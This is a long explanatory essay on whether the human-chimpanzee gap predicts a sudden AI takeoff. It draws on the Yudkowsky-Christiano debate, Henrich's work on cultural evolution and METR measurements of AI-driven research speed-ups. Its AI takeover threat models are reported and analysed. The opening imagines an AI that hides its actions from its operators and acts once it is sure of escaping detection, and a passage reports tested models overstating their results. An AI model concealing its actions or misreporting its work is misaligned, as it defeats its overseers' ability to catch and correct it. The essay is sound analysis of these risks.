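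A smooth rise in ability can also lead to a sudden change in behaviour. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators. If it expected them to catch it, it would do nothing suspicious. A slightly more capable AI that was certain it could hide everything might act at once, and its operators would have seen no smaller attempt first.

Yudkowsky relies on his argument about generality to explain the apes. He thinks chimpanzees are nearly useless because their minds are not general, and that AI developers could come across the kind of small addition that made human minds general.

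Christiano answers that developers aiming at generality would reach it earlier, in a system still weaker than a human. Yudkowsky calls this "very plausibly true", but he denies that years would then have to pass before anything overwhelming appeared. He argues that a developer can give a working program 100 times as much computing power, which nobody could do for an ape.

### Whether developers would miss something simple

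In 2020, Ngo had already split Christiano's argument into two questions. The first was whether there were simple changes that would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. The second was whether developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. Ngo gave a 50% chance of yes to the first and 30% to the second, and stressed that both numbers were rough. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%, but Ngo did not multiply them. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

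The 50% looks too low. *Are there simple changes to chimps*, a reply to Ngo, asks how humans could have evolved if no simple changes were available. Dozens of mutations would have had to arrive together by extraordinary luck.

Ngo also questions whether the changes, if they existed, would have helped a chimpanzee. Ngo gave a 40% chance that the main obstacle was that advanced culture is not very useful to a species with weaker general and social abilities. Ngo gave a 45% chance that culture was useful but selection did not favour it directly, which fits Christiano's view best. For example, a language needs a listener as well as a speaker, and speakers may lie, though Ngo notes that other kinds of cooperation overcame such barriers by starting among relatives. Ngo gave the remaining 15% to cultural skills being too complex for such a species to acquire. If Ngo's first or third explanation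 is right, abilities can suddenly become valuable or reachable once others are in place, and the same could happen in AI even if developers are always looking for such abilities.

Researchers also overlook promising ideas. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized early neural networks in *Perceptrons*, much of the field dismissed the approach, which later became its most successful. Ngo doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted that it could do so much for chimpanzees.

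How much such an oversight matters depends on how ideas combine with computing power. If the two are substitutes, steady growth in computing power smooths out the irregular arrival of ideas, but if they are complements, finding an idea late makes the jump bigger. For example, an idea that doubles what a system gets from its computing power adds the equivalent of 10 units if it is found when the system has 10, and 1,000 if it is found when the system has 1,000. Ngo thought ideas and computing power were becoming complements in modern machine learning.

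The objection that has held up best concerns what developers select for. They may want usefulness, but training can only reward what someone can measure. GPT-3's developers trained it to predict text and hoped that broader skills would follow. Ngo calls the gap between the abilities developers want and the ones they get "capabilities misspecification". Natural selection rewarded other things and still produced people who can do physics. An AI company that rewards easily measured tasks could likewise get abilities it didn't expect, or could fail for a long time to get one it badly wanted.

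### Knowledge that dies with its owner

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, goes further than Christiano and argues that the human jump is no evidence for a jump in AI. (The "sharp left turn" is a sudden widening of an AI's abilities that breaks whatever kept it well behaved.) In most species, nearly everything an animal learns dies with it. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, while natural selection updates the species' genes once. Culture let humans pass on some of what they learned. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 is passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

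That number depends on counting one update in a brain and one generation of selection as equal amounts of progress, which is a very loose comparison. But the argument could still hold despite a large error. If the figure were 1,000 times too high, culture would still be 100 times faster than selection.

Pope sees no comparable waste in AI training. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model, which learns from what people have already written down, rather than running billions of learners and deleting each one. They do start each new model from scratch, but if each used four times the computing power of the last, perfectly reusing all earlier models' training would add only the equivalent of a third of the newest model's computing power (1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3).

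A critic objected that many other animals learn from their parents by imitation and none of them made the jump humans did, so there must be some threshold that only humans crossed. Pope replied that these animals already pass on as much as their way of learning allows, so each generation gets the same head start, whereas each human generation can start further ahead than the one before. This describes the difference well but doesn't explain why humans could keep passing on more. Without that explanation, it is hard to be sure that AI has no similar jump still to come.

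Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, replies that culture takes more than passing ideas on. People also have to tell good ideas from bad ones and build on the good ones without limit. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, Byrnes writes, would come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in. The AI models on sale in January 2025 could take in what people knew, but they did not permanently learn the insights they reached in a conversation. If a later system could judge ideas in any field and keep the results, it might pull ahead of human knowledge as humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees. Byrnes guessed that this would happen more gradually than in a single training run.

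Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff and describes two ways it could happen. AIs could speed up AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time they contribute more than people do, or they could seek out new data that teaches them useful skills. Pope expects either to be less abrupt than the human jump. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says both routes closely resemble humans working out how to teach other humans, the process Pope says caused the human jump. Pope considers the first route only slightly similar to that process and the second moderately similar.

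### AI was useful before it matched people

Most of this argument took place before there was much evidence. The clearest point in Christiano's favour since then is that AI became worth a lot of money while still well short of people in general ability, whereas chimpanzees were never useful for even a small share of human engineering work. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026.

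Much of the rise from 3.2-fold to 8-fold growth could come from Anthropic's larger share of the combined revenue, without either company speeding up. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, 10-fold. If OpenAI grows 3.5-fold and Anthropic 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in a year that Anthropic starts with a fifth of the total, and 8-fold in a year that it starts with 70%. By November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was asking Christiano why revenue growth was slowing.

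Ngo foresaw that AI might earn money early, and explained why this would be little evidence about its ability to take control. People can fill in for whatever an AI does badly, so a system with large gaps is still useful. An animal in the wild has no such help and must be able to do everything it needs to survive. Early revenue therefore shows that AI and people working together improve gradually. An AI acting against people would not have their help, and its progress might look quite different.

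Christiano chose world output for the test, but it has not come close to doubling in four years, and this does not yet settle the question. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he expected output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly, because regulation and slow adoption would limit what weaker AI could do. Christiano could equally say that the four-year doubling has not begun yet.

### Longer tasks and one model ahead of the trend

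METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling times for this length in the first three rows below. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the length has recently been growing about tenfold a year, and that this growth will probably slow again.

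| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, whole period | 196.5 days | 3.6× |
| METR, from 2023, older set of tasks | 165.3 days | 4.6× |
| METR, from 2023, newer set of tasks | 130.8 days | 6.9× |
| *METR Time Horizons* | about 110 days | 10× |

Progress has sped up but has not jumped, and some of the difference between the second and third rows may come from changing the tasks. Forecasters who expected steady growth still underestimated the pace. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours early that year. According to the essay, the exact figure shouldn't be taken literally because there are so few very long tasks. A test that is running out of hard tasks could also miss a jump. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities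 are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best candidate for a jump in general ability. *Over eight months of progress in two* compares it with the earlier trend and finds progress at about four times the usual speed for two months. This is tiny compared with the 100,000-fold change Pope attributes to culture. The essay suggests that the jump may be temporary, because Anthropic may have given this model an unusually large amount of computing power, or partly an illusion, because the company may tune its models to its own benchmarks. A reader's comment on the essay adds that the next model, Opus 4.7, returned to the earlier trend. However, Opus models are smaller, so the comparison is not quite fair.

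Whether progress looks smooth can also depend on the measure. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes a later model that Anthropic kept for internal use. The model was 1.5 points ahead on the company's general index, or about a month of progress, but Mowshowitz saw a big jump on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence on AI speeding up AI research comes from a METR team that spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's index, which combines benchmark scores, the best estimate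 was 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

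This evidence favours Christiano on one point. He predicted that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it. Yudkowsky answered that "before" might mean a month, or even an hour. AI has now been giving moderate help with research for many months, and people have had time to measure that help.

A single doubling in pace does not show whether the feedback loop will run away. Suppose the next doubling takes another year. If every further doubling needs the same amount of progress, the following ones take six months, three months and so on, and the pace passes every limit within two years. If each needs twice as much progress as the one before, they keep arriving a year apart. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but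 took no part in the assessment.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly double the fastest pace of progress sustained before AI contributed much to research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July. People chose these points on a rising curve, and models can cross them without changing suddenly.

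### The run of mathematical results

Mathematics looks like a field in which AI crossed a threshold. In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that no AI had yet autonomously proved a long-standing conjecture. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz (October 2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, November 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

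The underlying ability may have improved fairly smoothly. One wrong step invalidates a proof, so a small drop in the error rate can greatly increase how many proofs a model completes. Suppose a proof has 100 hard steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 0.6% of its proofs. At 99%, it completes 37%, about 60 times as many. Real models can check their work and try again, which complicates the calculation, but anyone counting completed proofs would still see very few for years and then a great many.

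Mathematics is also unusually easy to train on. A program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof, so developers can train a model without a person marking its work. Byrnes singled out mathematics for this reason, contrasting it with law, military strategy and running a business, which have no such checker. This also fits Ngo's point that developers select for what they can measure.

AI models did much less well at open-ended research in the same months. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra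 at real work?*, published in November, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts.

The models became extraordinary at mathematics without becoming good researchers in general. This counts against the simplest version of Yudkowsky's view, in which one general ability brings competence in many fields at once. Yudkowsky could say that the models learned mathematics by a shallower route and that developers have yet to find the general core. He did say in 2021 that AI might get far in some fields this way first. But if developers could still find a general core after any amount of uneven progress, then uneven progress isn't evidence about whether one exists.

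The Epoch results also offer little support for expecting plenty of warning. When Epoch graded the same work for partial credit, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. A model can average 82% and still fail every task if its work is nearly right but never meets the standard. If the partial-credit scores keep rising steadily, models could go from passing none of the tasks to passing most of them quite quickly.

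### What Christiano expects now

Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, is now harder to cite as a reason for calm. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview he gave as a private citizen, he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He thinks the risk of an AI takeover in that year is closer to 10% than to 1%. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI companies to stop their work on better algorithms now. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes a lecture in Toronto in which he described a takeover as AI systems calling the shots "in the same sense that humans today call the shots".

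He can hold these views and still think the apes are weak evidence, since the forecast is based on what AI companies are doing. But the forecast fits poorly with his 2018 test. If superintelligence arrived within a year and transformed the economy soon afterwards, world output would not have time to double over four years first, so the takeoff would be fast by his definition.

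## Whether culture rather than individual intelligence explains human power

Forecasts like Christiano's assume that a much more intelligent system would also be much more powerful, just as humans are much more powerful than chimpanzees. Many anthropologists instead think human power comes mainly from cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that people pass on and improve over generations. They think a human brain can do very little without it.

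The strongest version of the objection is that the second species argument compares the intelligence of individuals, when human power comes from accumulated culture. Without what they have learned from others, people could not even make rope. People had brains much like today's long before anyone farmed, so better brains can't explain the growth in human power since then. Over that time, the stock of knowledge grew, and so did the number of people adding to it. On this view, an AI that is smarter than a human has overtaken only one member of the civilisation that controls the planet.

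David Chapman takes the historical part of this objection furthest in *Better without AI* (2023). He says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the technologies that made them much more powerful began to build up only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution. He adds that greater innate intelligence almost certainly did not cause the industrial revolution. The comparison with chimpanzees is too strong. People were making fire 400,000 years ago, and by 45,000 years ago they had spread to Europe and Australia, while chimpanzees stayed in the forests and savannas of Africa. The claim about the industrial revolution is much harder to dispute.

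### Explorers who died where other people lived

The best-known evidence for the power of culture comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), which retells the stories of several lost expeditions. OpenEvo's *Lost explorers* uses these stories to teach students how much survival depends on local knowledge.

In 1845 Sir John Franklin left England with two ships and 128 men to look for the North-West Passage. Ice trapped the ships in the Canadian Arctic, and everyone died. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, points out that most of the men were young and healthy, had the latest European equipment and had no children or old people to support, yet in three years they failed to learn how to survive. The Inuit could live in the same region because they knew how to hunt seals, find fresh water, build snow houses and heat them with seal-oil lamps, along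 with many other skills that nobody could work out in a lifetime.

About a decade before Franklin's expedition, John and James Ross took a smaller party to a nearby region and befriended an Inuit community, as Bayne describes in *Why Ross Survived When Franklin Died*. They learned from the Inuit about clothing, diet, shelter and transport, and came home after four Arctic winters. The Rosses presumably had similar brains to Franklin's officers but better teachers. Knowledge was not the only difference, since they also had fewer people to feed and could use stores from an earlier shipwreck.

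The explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate fish and cakes made from nardoo, a kind of fern. The explorers learned to gather and grind nardoo, and ate a lot of it, but kept getting weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers had probably missed the preparation steps that made it safe. Burke and Wills died, but King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

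The preparation of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, is an even better example of a tradition whose followers don't fully understand why it works. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, long soaking and toasting make the root edible, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over time. A clever cook who skipped a tedious step would notice nothing wrong at first and might never connect an illness years later with the skipped step.

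In a 2016 Project Syndicate article, Henrich illustrated the idea with an imagined survival contest between a troop of capuchin monkeys and a team of the reader's colleagues. Both parachute into an African forest with no equipment, and the team with more survivors after a year wins. Henrich expects the monkeys to win easily. Capuchins come from Central and South America, so they would not know the forest either, but they have fur, climb well and can live on raw food.

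The game lasts only a year, though, so its result doesn't settle which side would control the forest after 10,000 years. The explorers' stories are also limited, because they compare people with other people, whose brains are much alike. They can show how much culture matters among humans, but they aren't evidence that brains matter little between species. People invented the skills that kept the Inuit alive, and no other ape has ever lived in the Arctic.

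### How a population could lose its skills

If human power depends on shared knowledge, a group that loses contact with others might become less capable without becoming less intelligent. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) argues that this happened in Tasmania.

People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago over a land bridge. Rising seas covered it between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool by Henrich's count. Henrich writes that mainland Australians had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers.

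Archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in the 7,000-year-old layers at Rocky Cape, in northwest Tasmania. In layers 3,000 years younger, they found one for every fifteen. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago, a few centuries after fish bones did. Henrich doubts that the climate was responsible, because people in Tierra del Fuego, which is further south, had fishing nets, bows, sewn bark canoes, and bone-tipped arrows that each took 14 steps and seven tools to make.

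In Henrich's model, N people each try to copy the most skilled person they know. Most of them do worse. The most common result falls short of the teacher's skill by an amount α, which is large for skills that are hard to learn. But people's attempts vary, by an amount β, and through luck or experiment a few learners end up better than their teacher. The next generation copies the best of them. The average skill therefore changes in each generation by

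Δz̄ = −α + β(ln N + 0.577).

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having many attempts to choose from, since the best of 4,000 attempts is usually better than the best of 800. (The constant 0.577 comes from the bell-like curve, called a Gumbel distribution, that Henrich uses for the learners' results.) Skill grows only if

N > e^(α/β − 0.577).

With β = 1, for example, a fairly simple skill with α = 5 needs more than 83 learners, and a harder one with α = 8 needs about 1,670. Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the number needed by 2.7. Henrich estimates that a typical skill in Tasmania had about 800 learners out of a population of 4,000, after leaving out children, older people and the sex that did not do that work. The table gives the change in skill per generation before and after a fall from 4,000 learners to 800.

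| | 4,000 learners | 800 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Simple skill (α = 5) | +3.9 | +2.3 |
| Hard skill (α = 8) | +0.9 | −0.7 |

The same group can therefore keep improving at simple skills while losing hard ones. Henrich thinks this fits Tasmania, where stone tools improved slightly while bone tools disappeared. The model assumes that everyone has the same mental abilities, so differences between groups come only from the number of people who can learn from each other.

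### What archaeologists dispute

Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the “demographic turn” in Palaeolithic archaeology*, reject nearly every part of the Tasmanian story. They traced the comparison with "hundreds" of mainland tools to a rough guess about several tribes combined. Systematic counts exist for the tools that five Aboriginal groups used to get food:

| Group | Tools | Parts in those tools |
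|---|---|---|
| Tasmanians | 11 | 15 |
| Tiwi | 11 | 14 |
| Groote Eylandt | 13 | 32 |
| Pitapita | 15 | 63 |
| Arrernte | 16 | 42 |

The Tasmanian toolkit is at the low end but is not an outlier. The Tiwi had the most similar toolkit, but they also lived on islands with little outside contact, so they are not a clear counterexample to Henrich.

The bone tools are a more serious problem for Henrich's model. The only ones Tasmanians definitely stopped making were simple points, which take little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. They kept making bark canoes and woven baskets, which are much harder to make. The model predicts the reverse. Collard and colleagues suggest that people no longer needed the points, perhaps because they had used them to make clothing. The fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people ate, although Henrich replies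 that the later layers still contain seal bones but no fish bones.

Collard and colleagues found eight studies outside Tasmania that tested population size against some other explanation. In all six studies of hunter-gatherers, population size did not explain the results. The risk of food shortage and other features of the environment usually explained them better. The two studies that supported Henrich were of food producers. One of them, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), found that larger farming and herding groups had more tools and more complex ones. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* notes that critics have also pointed to small populations that kept very complex technologies.

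Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to the same group of critics later in 2016, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They mainly argue that census population is the wrong measure, because the model concerns everyone who shares information, and a small band that regularly meets its neighbours may belong to a very large pool of learners. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since nobody has a record of who learned from whom. They add that several laboratory experiments support the theory and that it depends little on the Tasmanian case alone.

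The experiments don't all agree either. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four others. The planes flew further over successive generations only when each person saw one other person's work, possibly because several designs were too much to keep in mind. In a computer task described in *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015), groups made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time. The best groups were large and only partly connected. Individual reasoning was also important in producing the innovations.

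Population size is therefore a doubtful explanation for the tools of hunter-gatherers. But the objection to the second species argument requires only that people's power depends on knowledge that none of them could have discovered alone. Franklin's men are good evidence for that, regardless of what happened in Tasmania.

### Chimpanzees that learn what they cannot invent

The claim that cumulative culture is unique to humans is too strong, given several findings since 2024. Researchers long held this view, and Vinding wrote in 2020 that only humans build on the inventions of their ancestors.

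In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues describe giving a box of peanuts to two groups of chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None of the 66 chimpanzees worked this out in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 more learned the skill once others around them were using it. Chimpanzees can therefore learn from others a skill that they had plenty of time to invent but didn't. In the same year, researchers reported that bumblebees could do something similar with a two-step puzzle.

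This ability is necessary for cumulative culture, but it doesn't show that wild chimpanzees have any. To look for signs of it, *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (2024), by Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues, compared genetic evidence of past migration between chimpanzee populations with the foraging techniques those populations use. The most complex techniques need a set of tools. For example, chimpanzees in the Congo punch a tunnel into a termite nest with a stout stick, then fish for the termites with a thin stem. Populations that shared such techniques tended to have exchanged migrants, which suggests that the techniques spread from group to group and that chimpanzees built them up from simpler ones. Nobody observed this directly, and the paper describes chimpanzee cumulative culture as incipient. Usually only female chimpanzees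 move to a new group, so techniques spread between groups mainly through them.

Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024) that human culture is distinctive because it can develop in so many directions, not because it accumulates. A young leafcutter ant queen starts a new colony with a piece of her mother's fungus, which has changed over millions of years of this farming. But the ants pass on only fungus this way, while people can add bronze, calendars and contract law to what they inherit. Morgan and Feldman suggest that this openness comes from the human ability to plan long sequences of steps with goals inside other goals, such as making an axe to fell a tree to build a boat to catch fish.

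If they are right, culture and intelligence are harder to treat as competing explanations. Individual minds do the planning with nested goals, so the most distinctive feature of human culture would depend on a feature of human brains. Their account of the mental ability is still a hypothesis, and Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory of greater mental capacity would explain the long plans about as well.

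### Alice, Bob and the Manhattan Project

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) applies this objection to AI in the most detail. Grace compares Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean and has furniture, electronics and instant access to information. Much of Bob's power came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, rather than his own.

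Bob also benefits from coordination. Alice can hope for an occasional meeting of several tribes at most, while Bob has banks, messaging and the internet. Grace writes that human-level intelligence gets you a "piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". She concludes that we should not expect an AI only as intelligent as one human to do much better than a Stone Age genius if it had to start alone.

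Grace also doubts that intelligence brings great power among people who share the same culture, because a modern genius lives much like anybody else. Someone twice as clever as another person doesn't get a phone that is twice as good. Clever people may earn more and buy a larger share of what society makes, but each adds almost nothing to the technology.

Writers on AI risk often imagine a system somewhat smarter than a person inventing weapons somewhat better than people's. Grace thinks this confuses what one person can do with what a society can do. About a hundred thousand people spent several years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people who ever lived, was among them, and the project still took years. Grace estimates that anyone who expects one slightly superhuman mind to match such a project is off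 by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

That factor combines very different kinds of work. In June 1944 the Manhattan Project employed about 129,000 people, about 125,000 of them building or running its plants. The scientists were a small minority, so one mind would have had to match far fewer than a hundred thousand thinkers, though it would still have needed someone to build the plants.

Grace's comparison also depends on people's contributions adding up. If 100,000 workers contribute equally, replacing one of them with someone twice as productive raises the total by 0.001%. But in some fields, the result depends on the best person rather than the sum. Grace's example is mathematics problems ranked by difficulty. If several people can solve problems at level 9 and nobody can solve one at level 10, humanity is stuck at level 9. The first AI to reach level 10 would surpass all of humanity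 by being slightly better than the best human. Whether a modest lead would bring an AI power depends partly on whether strategy and engineering are more like these mathematics problems or more like the Manhattan Project.

### Chollet on civilisation, and Yudkowsky's answer

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, made a broader version of the objection in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argues that most of our intelligence lies outside our brains, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. He writes that "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape" and that children who grow up without human company never develop normal human abilities. In his view, no individual could build a superhuman AI. Civilisation may build one, but that AI, like any individual human, could not build a better one by itself. It would join civilisation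 and contribute to its progress.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky responds to Chollet's essay almost line by line. For nearly every argument, he asks why it wouldn't also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are also part of a larger system and limited by their environment, but that didn't prevent humans, who are also apes, from becoming much more capable.

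Chollet points out that people with extremely high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that their brains are nearly the same size and design as everyone else's. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand (1/2¹⁰) would have all ten, too few for natural selection to do much to spread the genes. Complicated abilities are therefore nearly universal within a species, and the differences between people are comparatively minor. Nobody could have worked out what humans could do by observing that the cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket.

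This is a good answer to the claim that human geniuses mark the limit of intelligence. It gives weaker support to the claim that a modest lead is enough to take control. To explain why an AI could succeed where von Neumann did not, Yudkowsky imagines an enormous lead, with a brain 100 times as large that thinks a million times faster. Von Neumann did not take over anything, and his case is close to the best evidence there is of what a system only slightly above the human range could do.

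Yudkowsky thinks children who grew up without human company are weak evidence that the knowledge is all in the culture. An animal's visual system develops badly in total darkness, but that doesn't mean the light contains the instructions for building it. Evolution could rely on light being there, just as it could rely on children having other people around, but a designer could build a mind that didn't need other people.

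Chollet also denies that there is any such thing as general intelligence, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats guesswork when we average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but denies that it matters in our world. If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would say nothing about the next toss. Real sequences have patterns, so a method that looks for them does better. One old rule, due to Laplace, puts the chance of heads after M heads and N tails at

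(M + 1)/(M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two thirds. A person is more general than the rule because they can also notice that the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails.

Yudkowsky's strongest example is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go. It started with only the rules, played against itself, and in three days surpassed all human players, who had many centuries of knowledge to draw on. So a single system can sometimes overtake what a civilisation has accumulated. However, the program played about 4.9 million games in that time, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. It still needed a long history of trial and error, but got through it quickly because a computer can play a game of Go in a moment and the result is certain. Testing a drug or running a government doesn't give such fast and certain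 results.

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together over the internet. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that human brains combine inefficiently. But the game lasted four months, and the crowd played far better than most of its members could have alone, so the match is also evidence that brains do combine.

The disagreement is clearest over Chollet's claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but their computers were no faster than before. He guesses that progress might speed up 50-fold. If a fraction f of the time that research takes is thinking and the rest is waiting, the speed-up would be

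1 / (1 − f + f/1000).

The formula gives a speed-up of 50 only if thinking takes up about 98% of the time. The speed-up falls to about 10 if thinking takes up 90%, and to 2 if half the time is spent waiting for experiments. As Yudkowsky says, researchers who thought that fast would choose smaller experiments, so the share of time spent thinking would not stay fixed. But even a speed-up of 2 contradicts Chollet's claim that faster brains would make no real difference.

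### Steps that can happen only once

Vinding grants that humans far surpass chimpanzees but argues that nobody could surpass humans in the same way, because going from no language or cumulative technology to having both can happen only once. Humans already have physics, so a later species or machine could only improve on it. Similarly, biologists can still refine the theory of evolution, but the main outline of life's history has already been discovered. Vinding also places most of this change between early humans and people today, so he doesn't attribute it to a better brain.

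The chimpanzee findings complicate this picture. If chimpanzees have a little cumulative culture, humans did not start from zero. They began with a little and increased it enormously, and such an increase could happen again. Vinding could reply that the step from zero to one was the move to open-ended culture, which no other animal is known to have.

Yudkowsky had already addressed the same worry, which he called "one-time gains", in his 2013 report on intelligence explosions. He concedes that humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate much better, so the Moon landing exaggerates how much better a single human brain is. He compares this to an investor whose shares and bonds together returned 20%. The more of that return came from the shares, the less came from the bonds. Likewise, the more credit writing gets for nuclear weapons, the less is left for brains.

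He then objects that brains and writing don't work separately. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from one brain to another, they would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. Henrich agrees that both are needed, and calls cumulative culture the joint product of evolved mental abilities and social conditions. Gua, a chimpanzee the Kelloggs raised with their son, never said a word. When a result depends on two things multiplied together, there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. We can still ask what happens if only one of them increases, as Grace does when she imagines someone twice as clever in Bob's society.

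Even if humans are only 1% of the way past the threshold for sharing knowledge, that first 1% might have brought most of the gains. Yudkowsky imagines that a thousand beings who pass on 1% of what they learn could outcompete a hundred million who pass on nothing, and that a thousand who pass on everything might still lose to a hundred million who pass on 1%. Both results follow from a crude rule that a group's accumulated knowledge is proportional to its size times the share it passes on. In the second case, the thousand score 1,000 and the hundred million score a million, so it would take a million perfect sharers to match them.

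History gives some reason to doubt that the first step brought most of the gains. Yudkowsky asks why, if it did, growth after the printing press seems to have been greater than growth after speech or writing. His general reply is that each gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new gains have kept coming. He readily accepts that our ancestors crossed important thresholds, but is much less willing to believe that so young a species is nearly all the way past them, and is extremely sceptical that none lie ahead. For example, an AI might be able to rewrite its own source code and move onto more hardware, which humans can't do.

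The reply is persuasive against the claim that another large step is impossible, but it doesn't show that the next step would be as big as the last. Yudkowsky himself says that growth records can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains.

### One clever system or a million copies

The objection is strongest against scenarios in which a single system, slightly better than the best person, secretly outdoes everyone else. Grace doesn't expect an AI to achieve what a society achieves unless it works on the scale of a society. But software can be copied. If people rule because there are many of them and they share what they know, then a larger group of AIs that shared knowledge better could do the same, even if no member was cleverer than a person.

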